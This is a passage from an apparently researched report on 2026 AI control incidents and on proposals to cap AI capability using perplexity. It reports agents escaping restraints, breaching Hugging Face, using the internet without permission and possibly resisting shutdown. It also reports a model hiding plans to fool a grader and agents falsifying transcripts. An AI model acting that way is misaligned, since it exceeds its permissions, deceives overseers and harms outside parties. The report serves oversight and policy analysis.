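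These results led Anthropic to change its published view. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Training can make written reasoning less reliable too. If developers reward or penalize a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to hide its real reasons, as the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment did. Anthropic tries to avoid such rewards and penalties, but found that misconfigurations had introduced them in a fraction of its training runs.

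A model may also leave its most important thoughts out of its written reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview considered how to hide its actions from a grader but didn't write this down. Tools that examine a model's internal workings can sometimes reveal such thoughts, but in the Mythos 5 incident they gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

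Overseers also have to worry about models that behave well only when they recognize a test. Mythos 5 shows the opposite danger, that a model that treats the real world as a test may do harm it would otherwise avoid.

A model's written reasoning can also be accurate while the record of its actions is false. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied. The falsifications it saw were all small and easy to notice. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, though METR found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

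Monitoring still has considerable value. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents. But it built them after the incidents, so this doesn't test how well they would handle a strategy nobody has seen before.

### A capability gap or neglect

The evidence of neglect in the Hugging Face case is strong. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents were exchanging messages again.

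Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI says that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert also helps only if it leads to action. In June, staff received an alert and let the test continue, and in September the alert came quickly but the shutdown failed.

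Other facts suggest the agents' abilities mattered too. OpenAI had tested the July environment, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about and combined them. They also found a new way out after the first repairs. The September escape came only 33 days after OpenAI announced a much broader set of improvements.

METR found that some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group, which then achieved things no agent could have managed alone. A developer who tests one agent at a time could therefore overestimate the breaking level.

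One expert quoted by Scientific American denied that the AI had "gone rogue", saying it was given a task and cheated to complete it. METR's findings mostly support this view, as the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But the restraints were supposed to hold regardless of the agents' motives. An AI trying to escape unnoticed would probably not have crashed the service it depended on, so overseers might have had fewer warnings.

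Neglect and a low breaking level can both explain the failures, because the breaking level depends partly on how well people run the restraints. The way OpenAI ran its restraints in July, that level was below the ability of the models it was testing, even though those models were not superhuman in general. Better restraints might have held the same models, but the incidents don't show how much better they would have had to be.

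OpenAI could learn more by repeating the test with every safeguard on and telling the agents to try as hard as they can to escape. It has reported that agents became over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models. This measures how often agents try, not whether they could succeed. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and in July hundreds of agents used what a single agent had discovered.

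Comparing the agents with people would also help. If ordinary security testers could have escaped from the same environment in the same time, the restraints were weak. If the best human teams would have failed, the agents' superior ability is the more likely explanation. It also matters whether the September shutdown failed because of an ordinary fault or because the agent interfered with it.

OpenAI has published a detailed timeline and its own estimates of what its safeguards would have caught, but the independent inquiry did not check those estimates. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title as METR's report, explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards.

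## Proposals to cap how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Earlier writers had mostly asked which restraints could hold an AI at a given capability gap. Altman and Brockman wanted developers to stop the gap from growing until they could show they were ready for a larger one.

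### A limit that moves

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before its AI passes each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which OpenAI was finding harder by September.

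On the invented scale used earlier, suppose AI has reached 120 and gains 10 points a year, while the restraints can hold anything up to 130 and improve by 5 points a year. With no cap, both reach 140 in two years, leaving no margin. If developers instead agree to keep AI at 120 until the restraints can hold 140, they will have a margin of 20 points after the same two years.

If 120 is above the useful level, restrained AIs can do safety work during the wait. This turns Carlsmith's plan of staying in the sweet spot into a rule. But the wait ends only if the restraints keep improving. If models become harder to monitor, developers may never meet the condition and will be under pressure to relax it.

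Constantin notes that the essay doesn't specify how high the first limit would be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company can raise the limit whenever it judges its own safeguards sufficient, but it would not be if an outsider made that judgment, because a developer that could no longer monitor its models would then have to stop.

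*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders, argued that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI systems, but said that nobody at the company yet knew how to design a process for doing so. The 2026 essay likewise leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

### Beyond control even with good goals

OpenAI argues that a large enough capability gap would be a problem even if a superintelligence had the right goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought a superintelligence would be safe if it had the right goals and fatal if it did not.

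Wiener's point about off-switches helps explain why. A perfectly aligned AI might obey every order to stop, but people who could not follow what it was doing would not know when to give the order. If it redesigned the world's banking system in ways no economist could understand, people could still switch it off, but they would not know whether they should.

A defender of the older view could reply that a perfectly aligned AI would want people to stay in charge, so it would explain its plans and drop any that they could not understand. That may be right, but such an AI would hold back most of its ability. In effect it would apply OpenAI's limit to itself. People would have to trust it to choose the limit well and be sure that its goals were perfect, which is harder to check the further its abilities exceed theirs.

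A cap is also an unusual restraint because it applies to developers. If they comply, the AI that might outwit a restraint is never trained, but a rival company can easily defeat the cap by training that AI anyway. OpenAI therefore wants every leading developer to accept the limits, so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and it says its own September pause had "a real competitive cost".

### Perplexity as a yardstick

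Companies can't agree on a limit without a way to measure what they are limiting. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published eight days before the essay, proposed perplexity as the measure. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Perplexity scores these predictions by how low a probability the model gave, on average, to the text that actually came next.

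If the model gave probability p₁ to the first word that came next, p₂ to the second and so on up to the nth, then

loss = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

perplexity = 2^loss

Suppose a model gave the next three words in a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The surprisals of those words are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the model's loss is 2 bits per word and its perplexity is 4. On average, its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 1 bit per word and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better on both measures, and either can be calculated from the other, so people in this debate use "perplexity" and "pretraining loss" almost interchangeably.

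The loss also measures how far a model could compress the text. An ideal program could store the three words in 6 bits using the first model's predictions, and in 3 bits using the second model's. Pachocki thinks most of what AI can do comes from this ability to compress text, and that developers' many other techniques are mostly ways of harnessing it. A model that predicts the next line of a proof well probably has some grasp of the mathematics.

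*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It may also be a better basis for a limit than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with less. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A limit of 10^26 operations would have allowed most of those models.

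Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores going back to GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki considers the matter urgent because AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in how developers train models as early as 2027.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models could each compress a passage to 40 bits. If the first splits the passage into 20 tokens, its loss is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into 10 tokens, its loss is 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16, although both models predict the passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this, but scores also depend on which documents they use, so a limit that applied to every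 company would need a common test.

It is also unclear where on the scale the danger lies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A developer might know its next model's perplexity precisely and still not know whether the model could escape.

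### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

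He mainly objects that loss doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. This is how models learn to reason at length and work as agents, and it can make them much more capable while their pretraining loss stays the same.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal gives these figures:

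| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

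From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points, more than the entire illustrative 20-point window, with almost no change in loss. If the real window were that narrow, AI could cross it without triggering a loss limit. Kaplan writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound", which a cap needs.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. Companies usually want their models to test well, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make a model look weak. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes his concern that small changes to training could worsen a model's loss without making it less able, with almost no downside for the developer.

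His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps building smaller pretrained models and training them harder afterwards. A model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat if the task rewards cheating. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and according to the same report, it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Lorica adds that developers held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, so capability might jump once the limit rose.

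These objections are strong against a limit that uses loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed one. By Kaplan's own account, the limits would draw on "loss and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree mainly about what the other measurements should be and how much weight loss should get. Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add three things:

- a score for the finished model's overall capability, such as the Epoch index
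- direct tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Faisal also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, arguing that nobody else can check figures for models that are still secret. The auditors could look for the kind of gaming he describes, and they would partly settle who does the checking, which OpenAI's essay leaves open.

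Kaplan's measures are meant to fit with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After training a model that advances the frontier, developers would agree to wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next, and give people time to examine the model. The number of days matters a great deal, since a 30-day wait would have ended long before METR's review of Anthropic's July models was ready.

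### How much a loss limit would slow AI down

A limit that misses some progress could still be worth having if it catches the rest. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from that perplexity and the model's release date.

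Perplexity doesn't explain all the improvement over time. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release. The best scores for models of this kind rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent).

AI would cross the illustrative 20-point window in about 18 months at 13.3 points a year, and in about 35 months at 6.9. The extra 17 months would help overseers who used them well, and Ivanov says halving the pace might even be the right amount of slowdown. But he regards this as the most a limit could achieve, if his result applies to the leading companies' models at all.

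He isn't sure that it does. The companies behind these 19 models were free to improve their pretraining. Under a limit, they would move staff and computing power to the methods still allowed, so progress at fixed perplexity would probably be faster than 6.9 points a year.

OpenAI's history suggests that a loss limit can slow progress by much less than half. Mowshowitz notes that the company's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time except GPT-4.5. Perplexity has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a limit might slow the company more today.

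The graph may be misleading, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period and tested on only a small amount of unseen text. Some critics also objected that OpenAI had measured perplexity on computer code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov got much the same answer with code, web pages and other text, which makes that objection less worrying.

### The overseers' half of the gap

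Perplexity and the Epoch index measure only the AI's capabilities, not its overseers', and the speed of AI research shows how fast the AI's capabilities may change. OpenAI says the limits could loosen as human abilities grow, but neither company has proposed a way to measure those abilities. Perplexity would be a poor measure because overseers' work doesn't consist of predicting the next word in a document.

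Developers would also have to decide which people to compare the AI with. Suppose an unaided expert scores 100 on the invented scale, a team with trusted AI tools scores 140, and a new AI scores 150. A cap of 20 points above people would forbid the new AI if it were compared with the expert but permit it if it were compared with the team. Drexler and Narayanan would choose the team. Carlsmith would first want to know whether the team could trust its tools.

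Kaplan's tests of whether a model can evade monitors come closest to measuring both the model and its overseers, because the result depends on both. If the same model slips past an old monitor in 30 per cent of trials and a new one in 5 per cent, oversight has improved. But such tests would not measure much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026, when alerts arrived but the response to them failed. The agents' perplexity would not reflect that failure either, because it doesn't depend on how people respond to alerts.

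Lorica argues that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. Companies could begin with records they already have or could easily keep. OpenAI could publish how often its staff meet the company's new 30-minute deadline for severe alerts. It could also stage mock escapes without warning its overseers and report how many they stopped in time.
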